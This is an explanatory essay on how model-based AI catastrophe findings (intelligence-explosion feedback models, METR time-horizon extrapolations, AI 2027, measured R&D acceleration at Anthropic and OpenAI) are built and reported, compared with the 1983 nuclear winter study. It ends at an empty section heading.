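# Communicating model-based catastrophe findings about AI to policymakers

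## What is a model-based catastrophe finding about AI?

A model-based finding is a conclusion about an event that nobody has observed. Researchers reach it by writing down a set of assumptions and rules and working out what follows, by calculation or computer simulation. Atmospheric scientists predicted "nuclear winter" this way, by calculating how smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, and climate scientists similarly estimate how much warming a given path of emissions would cause. Several recent warnings about artificial intelligence are also model-based. Many of them concern an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that would result from AI systems doing AI research. The early computer scientist I. J. Good used the phrase in 1964, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*. Their report covers an expert workshop that Georgetown University's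 Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

A climate model, or a model of AI research, is a set of equations or rules that represents part of the world. The word "model" can confuse newcomers because people who work on AI also use it for a trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot.

Researchers rely on such stand-ins because they have no past cases to count, as they would for floods or plane crashes, and cannot safely run the experiment. To learn whether fully automated AI research would accelerate out of control, a company would have to automate it fully and wait, and it might be unable to reverse the result. For now, people can observe only the stages before full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on its own research and development (R&D).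 In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of this work on their own, with people supervising only from a distance, and by August they did 26%. Researchers need a model to get from the company's measurements of its current work to a claim about what would happen at 100%.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

Climate science has the most settled vocabulary for talking about futures of this kind. A projection is what a model yields if stated conditions hold, with no claim that they will. *Projection*, a glossary entry from the Swiss climate-services centre (NCCS), notes that the assumptions "may or may not be realized". The entry repeats the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. A scenario is one described path into the future, chosen for study and not necessarily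 the most likely. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* requires a scenario to be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and adds that it is not a forecast.

The claim that "a year's worth of AI progress will take five weeks" is based on a projection by Chan and colleagues. In that projection, progress would run ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, research effort remained as productive as it has been in the historical data, and no other bottleneck emerged. A critic who points to a bottleneck shows that the projection may not apply, even if the calculation is correct. For a policymaker, that can matter as much as an error in the calculation.

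As a forecast, the same sentence needs a date and a probability, and events can count against it. One miss does not refute a forecaster who said 30%, but a long run of misses would. In a scenario, the sentence describes an episode in which, for example, an automated laboratory does a year's work in five weeks, and the writer asks what the government does next. Readers can object that the episode is implausible or contradicts an earlier part of the scenario, but the scenario has not failed merely because the episode doesn't happen that year.

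By the IPCC's definition, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as someone calls it "most likely", even without any new calculation.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right processes and equations. Both are easy to find in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates a loop in which AI supplies research labour that improves AI software, and the improved software then supplies more research labour. The simulation holds computing power fixed.

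The results depend mainly on three numbers. The first is how much faster software research goes at the moment AI takes it over. The second measures whether the labour that each improvement adds outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one; progress speeds up if it does and slows down otherwise. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches some physical or mathematical limit. Forethought's researchers gave each number a range, ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), and counted how often progress passed a given speed. The feedback model's probability is the share of runs that passed that speed, for instance about 60% for more than three years of progress within one year.

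That probability reflects uncertainty about the three numbers but not about the loop itself. Every run assumes that progress follows smooth trends and that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power to a particular degree, so more runs would not reveal an error in either assumption. Forethought's researchers list the model's simplifications and write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they stand by the rough size of the effect.

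Participants at the Georgetown workshop kept talking past one another, which showed how far apart experts are on structure. Toner and colleagues sorted their views into four pictures. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of the research and the gains compound. In the "fizzle" picture, the same automation happens, but research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off. In the "Amdahl's law" picture, named after a rule from computer engineering, the whole process moves only as fast as the parts that AI cannot do. In the "expanding pie" picture, automation keeps uncovering new kinds of work that only people can do. Explosion and fizzle differ mostly in one number, and a model like Forethought's can generate either. It cannot generate the other two because its starting assumption is that AI has already replaced every human researcher.

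Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will show early enough which of these views is right. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. Each group had a reason to expect that evidence against its view would not last. A policymaker who waits for evidence to show which model is right may therefore still be waiting when a catastrophe happens.

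### Four ways of making a finding about AI

Public warnings about AI sound much the same whatever their basis, so it helps to ask how someone arrived at the claim.

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring something over several years and extending the line. People most often extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here is the time the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the time horizon, and Toner and colleagues consider the trend regular enough to be unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. Chan and colleagues mention "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends, under which AI systems would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. An extrapolation also rests on a model, but a very simple one that assumes the trend will continue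 without including a reason why it should.

Feedback models such as Forethought's specify what causes what, so they can represent a break in the trend, which a straight-line extrapolation cannot. They also require more assumptions, many of them about conditions that have never existed.

Written scenarios come a step after the modelling. "AI 2027", a narrative published in April 2025, drew on a quantitative research supplement that relied on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI assistance. A narrative also needs decisions by companies and governments, which the writers have to supply from their own judgement. "AI 2027" is also a named scenario, meaning a scenario or finding that people know by a short label.

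Expert probability estimates are judgements rather than model outputs. According to Lermen (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's essay, *Automating AI Research* (2026), sets out evidence at length and describes the conclusion as reluctant, but there is no procedure by which another person could derive 60% from the same evidence. Sometimes experts give no figure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Semafor quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, which one reader may take to mean 2% and another 40%. Calibrated language is meant to prevent this by tying words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability.

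Combined in a survey, judgements are still judgements. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that 53% of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as a more than tenfold acceleration of technological progress in general within five years. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration of AI progress, so a person could consistently accept one claim and reject the other.

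In practice the methods mix, because models also rely on judgement. Part of Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up comes from a survey of five researchers. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that this amounted to asking five laboratory employees to guess, and saw no argument for the model's range for the limits of software. The complaint is fair, and Forethought's researchers themselves write of guesswork, but a critic can find a guess in the model, replace it and see how much the answer changes, which is not possible with Clark's 60%.

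### From a model run to a decision

Several steps lie between a calculation and a law: a result, a summary sentence, a headline or name, a messenger, an official and a decision. At each step, people shorten what they received. This can be framing, which is choosing what to stress when the same facts could be presented in several ways, or distortion, which changes the content of the finding, for example by presenting a worst case as the expected case. The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026, and we can follow its five-week result through the first few steps.

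The body of the paper gives the result with its conditions and notes that the evidence on diminishing returns rests on "limited data and stylized modeling assumptions". A summary has no room for these details. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a condensed version for policymakers from the institute where Chan works, leaves out both the five-week figure and its conditions. It keeps the words "could" and "preliminary" but omits the paper's caveat that the evidence is mixed. The summary contains nothing false, but a minister who read only that version could not tell which new fact ought to change her mind.

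Headlines lose more of a finding's conditions. The paper ends by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Stan (2026), writing for the technology site The Next Web, used only the quoted words in the headline *The window for action may close*, which reads like a statement about this autumn without the condition. Olson (2026), writing for the news site Axios, kept a weaker condition in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, since AI can begin improving itself well before an intelligence explosion. Olson also reported the authors as saying that self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, where they had written "could". Olson also called the five-week projection a scenario. Further down, the same article describes the explosion as far from certain and lists the main obstacles, so readers who get that far see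 the correction.

The figure made a headline in China. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 for the financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that a year of today's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. The article gives two of the three conditions alongside the number. It covers the third, that no other bottleneck emerges, in substance some paragraphs later, in a long discussion of frictions.

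The messenger matters because most people judge a claim they cannot check by who makes it. The paper has 22 authors, but the Chinese headline presents it as the first paper on the subject by Geoffrey Hinton, the "godfather of AI", and Olson singles him out too. Neither article names Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, the two other researchers whose estimates the five-week result depends on. A famous messenger draws attention to a warning, but the argument may then turn to the messenger's record, or to why scientists employed by OpenAI and Anthropic are warning about what their employers are building. That can start a backlash, the organised or widespread rejection of a warning or of those who give it, even if nobody has challenged the model.

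Officials then have to match the warning to actions their office can take. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that officials can overlook alternatives at this point, because narratives of AI catastrophe favour centralised control and leave less room for other approaches. They say much the same of the opposing camps, the enthusiasts who reject regulation and the critics who focus on present harms. Their close reading of one manifesto-like text from each camp makes this effect plausible, but it cannot show that any particular government considered fewer options as a result.

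Chan and colleagues call for reporting duties, tools for slowing automated research, and emergency plans. The case for these measures depends both on the model's equations and on views about acceptable risk, the downsides of delay, and how far to trust a government with the power to stop research. Two people who agree on every parameter may therefore still disagree about whether to have an embedded auditor.

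### Attention, belief and decision

A warning can have three separate effects: people notice it (attention), accept it (belief), or change a law, budget or policy because of it (decision). Commentators often treat attention as proof of the other two.

Attention is the easiest to show, through press articles, web searches, downloads and mentions in parliamentary hearings. The coverage of 28 September is evidence only of attention. There was little attention before the recent warnings. Toner and colleagues found that the idea of automated AI research was widespread among the companies building frontier AI but almost unheard of in many other circles.

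To find out whether a warning changes what people believe, researchers have to ask them. A survey shows what people think at one moment but not why, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to have read the warning. An experiment gives better evidence. Researchers show the warning to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare their answers with the other half's, preferably again some weeks later.

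To show that a warning led to a decision, the evidence has to show that a policy changed and that the change was connected to the warning. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that a White House national security memorandum and the EU's AI Act both treat AI that develops better AI as a key concern. This shows that the drafters had noticed the danger and that some of them probably took it seriously. The drafting record would have to show whether the warning altered any duty in either document, through what the text required before and after the warning and the reasons the drafters gave. Chan and colleagues complain that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what the companies must report. An amendment that closed this gap would count as a decision if papers showed that legislators adopted it because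 of the warning, whereas a speech about the closing window would not.

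## How much of an AI warning depends on the model's assumptions?

Simple arithmetic on published data gives either early 2027 or the middle of 2028 as the date by which AI systems will be able to do a month of skilled work on their own. The two dates differ only in the growth rate used to calculate them. A reader who sees one of them in a headline cannot tell that somebody had to choose between two rates.

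### Extending the time-horizon trend

Both dates start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fits a curve showing how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 31 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Counting from the model's release, AI systems would reach a working month in a little over 14 months (February 2027) at the faster rate, or about 32 months (July 2028) at the slower one.

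The choice between the rates depends on whether the 2024 speed-up will last. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, arguing that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will by then take up a sizable share of the companies' spending on computing power.

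*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, provides a more formal test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked each against later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's. Two straight lines described those three best, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several other curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The candidates ranged from a constant rate to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Since the main test looked only six months ahead, it is weak evidence of which curve to trust for three years.

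The choice of a 50% success rate matters at least as much, because few employers would hand a month's work to someone who fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on an earlier version of the test, the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Going from 27 minutes to a working month takes about eight and a half doublings. If the 80% horizon grows at the same two rates, that would take about 25 months at the faster rate or about four and a half years at the slower one. The upper end of the 50% estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

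By comparison, METR's later correction makes little difference. In March 2026, METR fixed its method and lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut to the starting value delays reaching the working-month mark by only one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one.

The tasks themselves are a bigger worry. METR (2026) notes that its tasks, unlike real work, are well defined and need little background knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular body of code. A computer can also grade them, and AI companies train their models heavily on work of that kind, so the scores tend to overstate the models' ability. Different conventions for timing people could also shift the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that of 35 groups of tasks in one part of the test, eleven had public solutions and another ten consisted of public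 tasks, which models may have seen in training. That would raise scores on only some tasks, so a single discount could not correct for it.

METR has also looked into the gap between tests and real work. Its *Notes* summarise a study of code written by AI agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of that code.

The test also cannot reliably measure very long horizons. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and in May METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore could not confirm a 167-hour horizon if an AI system had one today.

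Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, measures how coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) perform for the company's researchers. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours on real work, well below the 12 hours METR had measured on its test tasks for another company's model nine months earlier.

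Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His case that they overstate it is strong. His evidence that the gap is widening relies on an 80% success rate between June and October, and the published 50% figures are more favourable. Agents now succeed more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that the time horizon at OpenAI has at least doubled since then. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the data don't firmly support either reading.

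### A feedback loop in one equation

One equation can show how much a feedback model can depend on a single number. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the same feedback loop as Forethought's simulation. A simplified version of its argument follows.

Let S be the level of AI software and R the total research effort that has gone into it, and let S = R^r. The exponent r measures how strongly software improves with research effort. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software level. If r is below 1, the software level less than doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research, so assume that the effort added each month is proportional to S.

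Now let the software double. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did, because ideas have become harder or easier to find. Effort also arrives twice as fast as before. Dividing the first by the second shows that each doubling takes 2^((1-r)/r) times as long as the one before it. That factor is less than 1 when r is above 1, and more than 1 when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are these:

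| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | just over 3 years |

With r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months, counting the first. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. The equation no longer describes anything real at that point, since software cannot become infinitely good. With r = 0.8, the model produces a long slowdown instead of an explosion.

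After a year, the doubling times in the two worlds differ by less than two months (second column). Nobody can measure software progress that precisely, so policymakers would struggle to tell which world they were in. Forethought's researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months.

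That interval makes r uncertain too, because r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubled every 8 months, for example, a software doubling time of 5 months would give r = 1.6 and one of 14 months would give r = 0.57, so the same measurement is consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle. Forethought's researchers settled on a software doubling time of about 6 months, between the 8-month figure for training and the roughly 4-month figure for the cost of running models. They judged that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1. But they use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and they describe software progress as very hard to measure.

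The equation relies on several simplifying assumptions. It holds r constant, although good ideas may run out, and assumes that AI takes over every research task at once. It also keeps hardware fixed, which understates progress if companies keep buying chips. The most generous assumption is that doubling software doubles useful research, even though researchers also need computers to run experiments. With r = 1.2, the loop speeds up only if each doubling of software raises useful research effort by more than 78%. If scarce computing power held the gain to 74%, each doubling would take about 2% longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

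Forethought's researchers also examine the other bottleneck, training time, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. If no doubling can take less than three months, there is no singularity, because progress settles into a steady pace instead of speeding up without limit. But with r = 1.2, the limit adds less than two months to the first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better. A critic can therefore be right that a bottleneck rules out a runaway explosion, even though the change that worries a government still arrives almost as soon as it would have without the bottleneck.

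Forethought's researchers answer both objections by noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper, so the bottlenecks may ease as software improves. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model to include several research fields that help one another and an economy that spends part of its growing output on research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The remaining dispute is whether automation will advance that fast, which can't be worked out from the equations.

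Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in the product, and the interviews cannot separate these two influences. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take explosive growth seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part.

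### The curve behind "AI 2027"

The timeline forecast that accompanied "AI 2027" built an acceleration into the time-horizon trend. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and their coauthors estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to outperform the best human programmers while also being fast and cheap. One of their two methods extended METR's trend to a horizon they judged long enough for the job. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each gap between those tests and real work.

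In the trend method, the authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that horizons should double more easily as they grow, because someone who can handle a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one day to two may require a good deal of extra planning.

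In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal attacked the curve. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. The horizon then becomes infinite on a fixed date that hardly depends on today's abilities.

If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, METR's January figures imply that AI systems' time horizon will grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month in about 12 months, and become infinite in about 29. Under the same assumptions, an imaginary system that can manage only one-second tasks would reach a working month in about 25 months. At a constant 89 days per doubling, it would need more than four and a half years. Making the starting point 19,000 times worse therefore delays the working-month forecast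 by only about 13 months, which suggests that the forecast mostly reflects the shape of the curve. titotal also objected that the authors had offered little evidence for that shape and had not shown that it matched past data.

In a public reply, Lifland acknowledged several of the errors, and the team revised the model, but he defended an accelerating curve as plausible for the reason the forecast had given. His defense is compatible with the criticism, because a good reason to expect some acceleration does not establish a rate of 10%. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after twenty times the length of the first doubling instead of ten.

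The team later replaced the model. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified its successor to eight parameters and estimated that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032, according to METR's list of notes. Newspaper readers who knew the scenario only by its title could not tell that a related model with fewer assumptions gave a date about five years later than the one in the title.

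### What METR measured at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how far AI was already speeding up research at the company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

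News reports led with the finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That figure is METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks, and "before" means the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The judgement is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the slope of the index before October 2025 with the slope since, and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this it inferred that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

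*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about the slope if METR's method is right, while the wider range shows what other defensible methods would have given. At 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain, but a reader who sees only the confidence interval would think that possibility had been ruled out.

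Including the models of all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The figure also depends on which Anthropic models are counted. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure for Anthropic's models was higher because it included unreleased ones.

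METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, but it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and did little of the important work alone.

Writers can truthfully report that AI has made work at Anthropic twelve, eight or two times as fast in the same year, depending on which kind of work they mean, so those who want a more dramatic number can find one. In informal polls, the company's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The company had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied each researcher's effective output had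 more than doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old and some standard economic assumptions held. Other METR researchers disputed his assumptions.

METR's figure also describes the past, though readers soon used it to forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That forecast depends on a feedback model with r above 1 and no serious bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

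Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" to go faster. This is a real safety concern that also coincides with the company's commercial interest. Because critics cannot replace a hidden number and rerun the analysis, the public has to take the finding partly on expert judgement.

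METR's trustworthiness therefore matters more than usual. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and one member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Its record is a reason to trust it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the company's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

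METR also had access to the private version of a later risk report. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

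### OpenAI's smaller figure

OpenAI's November study appeared less than two weeks after METR's and was much less alarming. On OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the industry's leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times that figure, whereas METR had found a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic. Mother Jones compared the two studies and noted that OpenAI had published the richer data.

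The two factors use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent models with its earlier ones. The OpenAI comparison is between one company and the whole industry over overlapping periods, so any recent industry-wide speed-up raises both sides of that comparison and partly cancels out. METR's 1.4 for all developers may be a fairer comparison for OpenAI's figure, and it leaves a much smaller gap. Some of the remaining gap could reflect a real difference between the companies, but the redactions make that hard to judge.

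OpenAI's other results show how researchers can rely heavily on AI while overall progress speeds up only a little. Agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day the researcher worked. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team or 30% of its computing power for three months to keep the agents. But the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, and staff credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models. OpenAI had already warned in its September study, *Research acceleration* (2026), that bottlenecks would probably make the overall pace of research rise less than such measures of activity.

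## How was the nuclear winter finding made and presented?

*Nuclear winter* (1983), by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, was the first published calculation of how far smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. It appeared in the journal Science and soon became known as TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

Part of the method came from studying Mars. The spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in late 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm, and its instruments showed the dusty air warming while the ground cooled. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine Parade, Sagan (1983) recounts how he, Pollack and Toon applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth. The cooling they calculated, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed with measurements. This checked their treatment of dust against real events, but only for temperature changes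 far smaller than those they would predict for a nuclear war.

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (Reason magazine, 1985) reports that Turco read their work and realised that the loss of sunlight could cause a severe drop in temperature. He also coined the name "nuclear winter".

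### From a war to a temperature

The TTAPS team began by choosing a war scenario. In their baseline case, the two superpowers set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT). They use a fifth of that yield on urban or industrial targets and most of the rest in ground-level explosions at military sites such as missile silos.

They then estimated the smoke by multiplying the burned area by the fuel burned per unit of area and by the share of that fuel that rises as smoke. Sagan (1983) gives the values in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal Foreign Affairs. In the inner cities, 12,000 square kilometres burn, with 10 grams of fuel consumed per square centimetre and 1.1% of it rising as smoke, which comes to about 13 million tonnes. The suburbs contribute more, about 124 million tonnes, because the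 team assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of them burn and that 3.6% of the fuel becomes smoke. With wildfires included, the total was about 225 million tonnes.

Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, whereas ordinary dust mostly scatters it. The sooty air heats up and the ground below it cools. In the baseline case, only a few percent of normal sunlight reached the ground. The average land temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to −23°C after three weeks and took three months to rise back above freezing.

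A much smaller simulated war gave almost the same result. Its 1,000 explosions, totaling 100 megatons, hit only cities and caused two months of frost. Sagan's table of cases helps to explain how a fiftieth of the yield could do this.

| Case | Explosions | Share of yield on urban or industrial targets | Share of burned inner-city fuel that becomes smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 megatons, baseline | 10,400 | 20% | 1.1% |
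| 100 megatons, cities only | 1,000 | 100% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 megatons, military targets only | 2,250 | 0% | no fires assumed |

As Reason noted, the number of explosions over cities differs by only a factor of about two between the first two cases. The team also assumed that three times as much of the inner-city fuel turns into smoke in the smaller war as in the baseline case. The notes under the table list this difference without explaining it, and readers of Parade learned only that "a mere 100 megatons" would be enough. Like the exponent r in Forethought's model of AI research, the smoke fraction is a single number that can determine the result, and almost nobody outside the field would have known to ask about it.

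### What the model left out

The team used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculates how conditions change with height. Because the model has no winds to carry smoke sideways, the team assumed that the smoke and dust spread instantly and evenly across the Northern Hemisphere, as Physics Today explained in 1985.

The model treated land and sea separately, so heat stored in the oceans could not warm the continents. It also had no seasons, because it used annual-average sunlight. In Parade, Sagan wrote that land away from the coasts would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war". He must have inferred this from the calculation, since a model without seasons cannot simulate a summer war.

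In Foreign Affairs, Sagan reported preliminary estimates that winds and oceans would reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his policy discussion to allow "a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects that could keep the smoke aloft for longer, so his omissions did not all make the danger look greater. But a figure that includes a margin of safety is not a best estimate, and an official comparing this danger with others needs to know how much of the figure is margin.

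The assumption that smoke spreads evenly drew the sharpest technical criticism. Reason called it a worst case because any gap lets in a great deal of light, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose an even layer of smoke lets through 14% of the sunlight. If the same smoke gathers over half the sky, the doubled layer lets through only 2%, but the clear half lets through everything, so the average rises to 51%. How much this matters depends on how quickly the gaps close.

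### The magazine before the journal

Almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 22–26 April 1983, before the team presented them to the public. The same month, the organisers of a planned public conference hired a public-relations agency, whose campaign eventually cost $100,000, as Reason reported from an interview with the agency's chairman.

Sagan's article appeared in Parade on 30 October. More than 10 million Americans received the magazine, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The conference opened in Washington the next day. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reports that Sagan told the audience he wished his findings were only a Halloween ghost story. Science published the technical paper on 23 December. Sagan had written his policy argument for Foreign Affairs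 while that paper was in press.

Critics thought the publicity campaign ran ahead of the evidence. The April meeting weakens that charge, because many more scientists had examined the work than usually review a paper. But for almost eight weeks after the public heard the conclusion, most outside experts had no published paper to check it against. The organisers had also chosen the April reviewers, so the reviewers' approval could not replace open criticism.

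Sagan was the public face of the study but contributed relatively little of the science, according to the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors and is cited in Smithsonian magazine. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. Sagan's fame therefore publicised and protected the work, but it also tied the finding to his politics and manner.

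The finding was worded more firmly for the public than for scientists. The paper in Science called its results "necessarily imprecise". The scientific text quoted in Smithsonian magazine states that human extinction "cannot be excluded", while Parade called it "a real possibility". The first phrase expresses a lack of knowledge, and the second sounds like a modest probability. Parade did warn that the team might have overlooked something important, but Sagan immediately added that earlier studies of nuclear weapons had usually erred by underestimating the harm.

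### From a threshold to a safe arsenal

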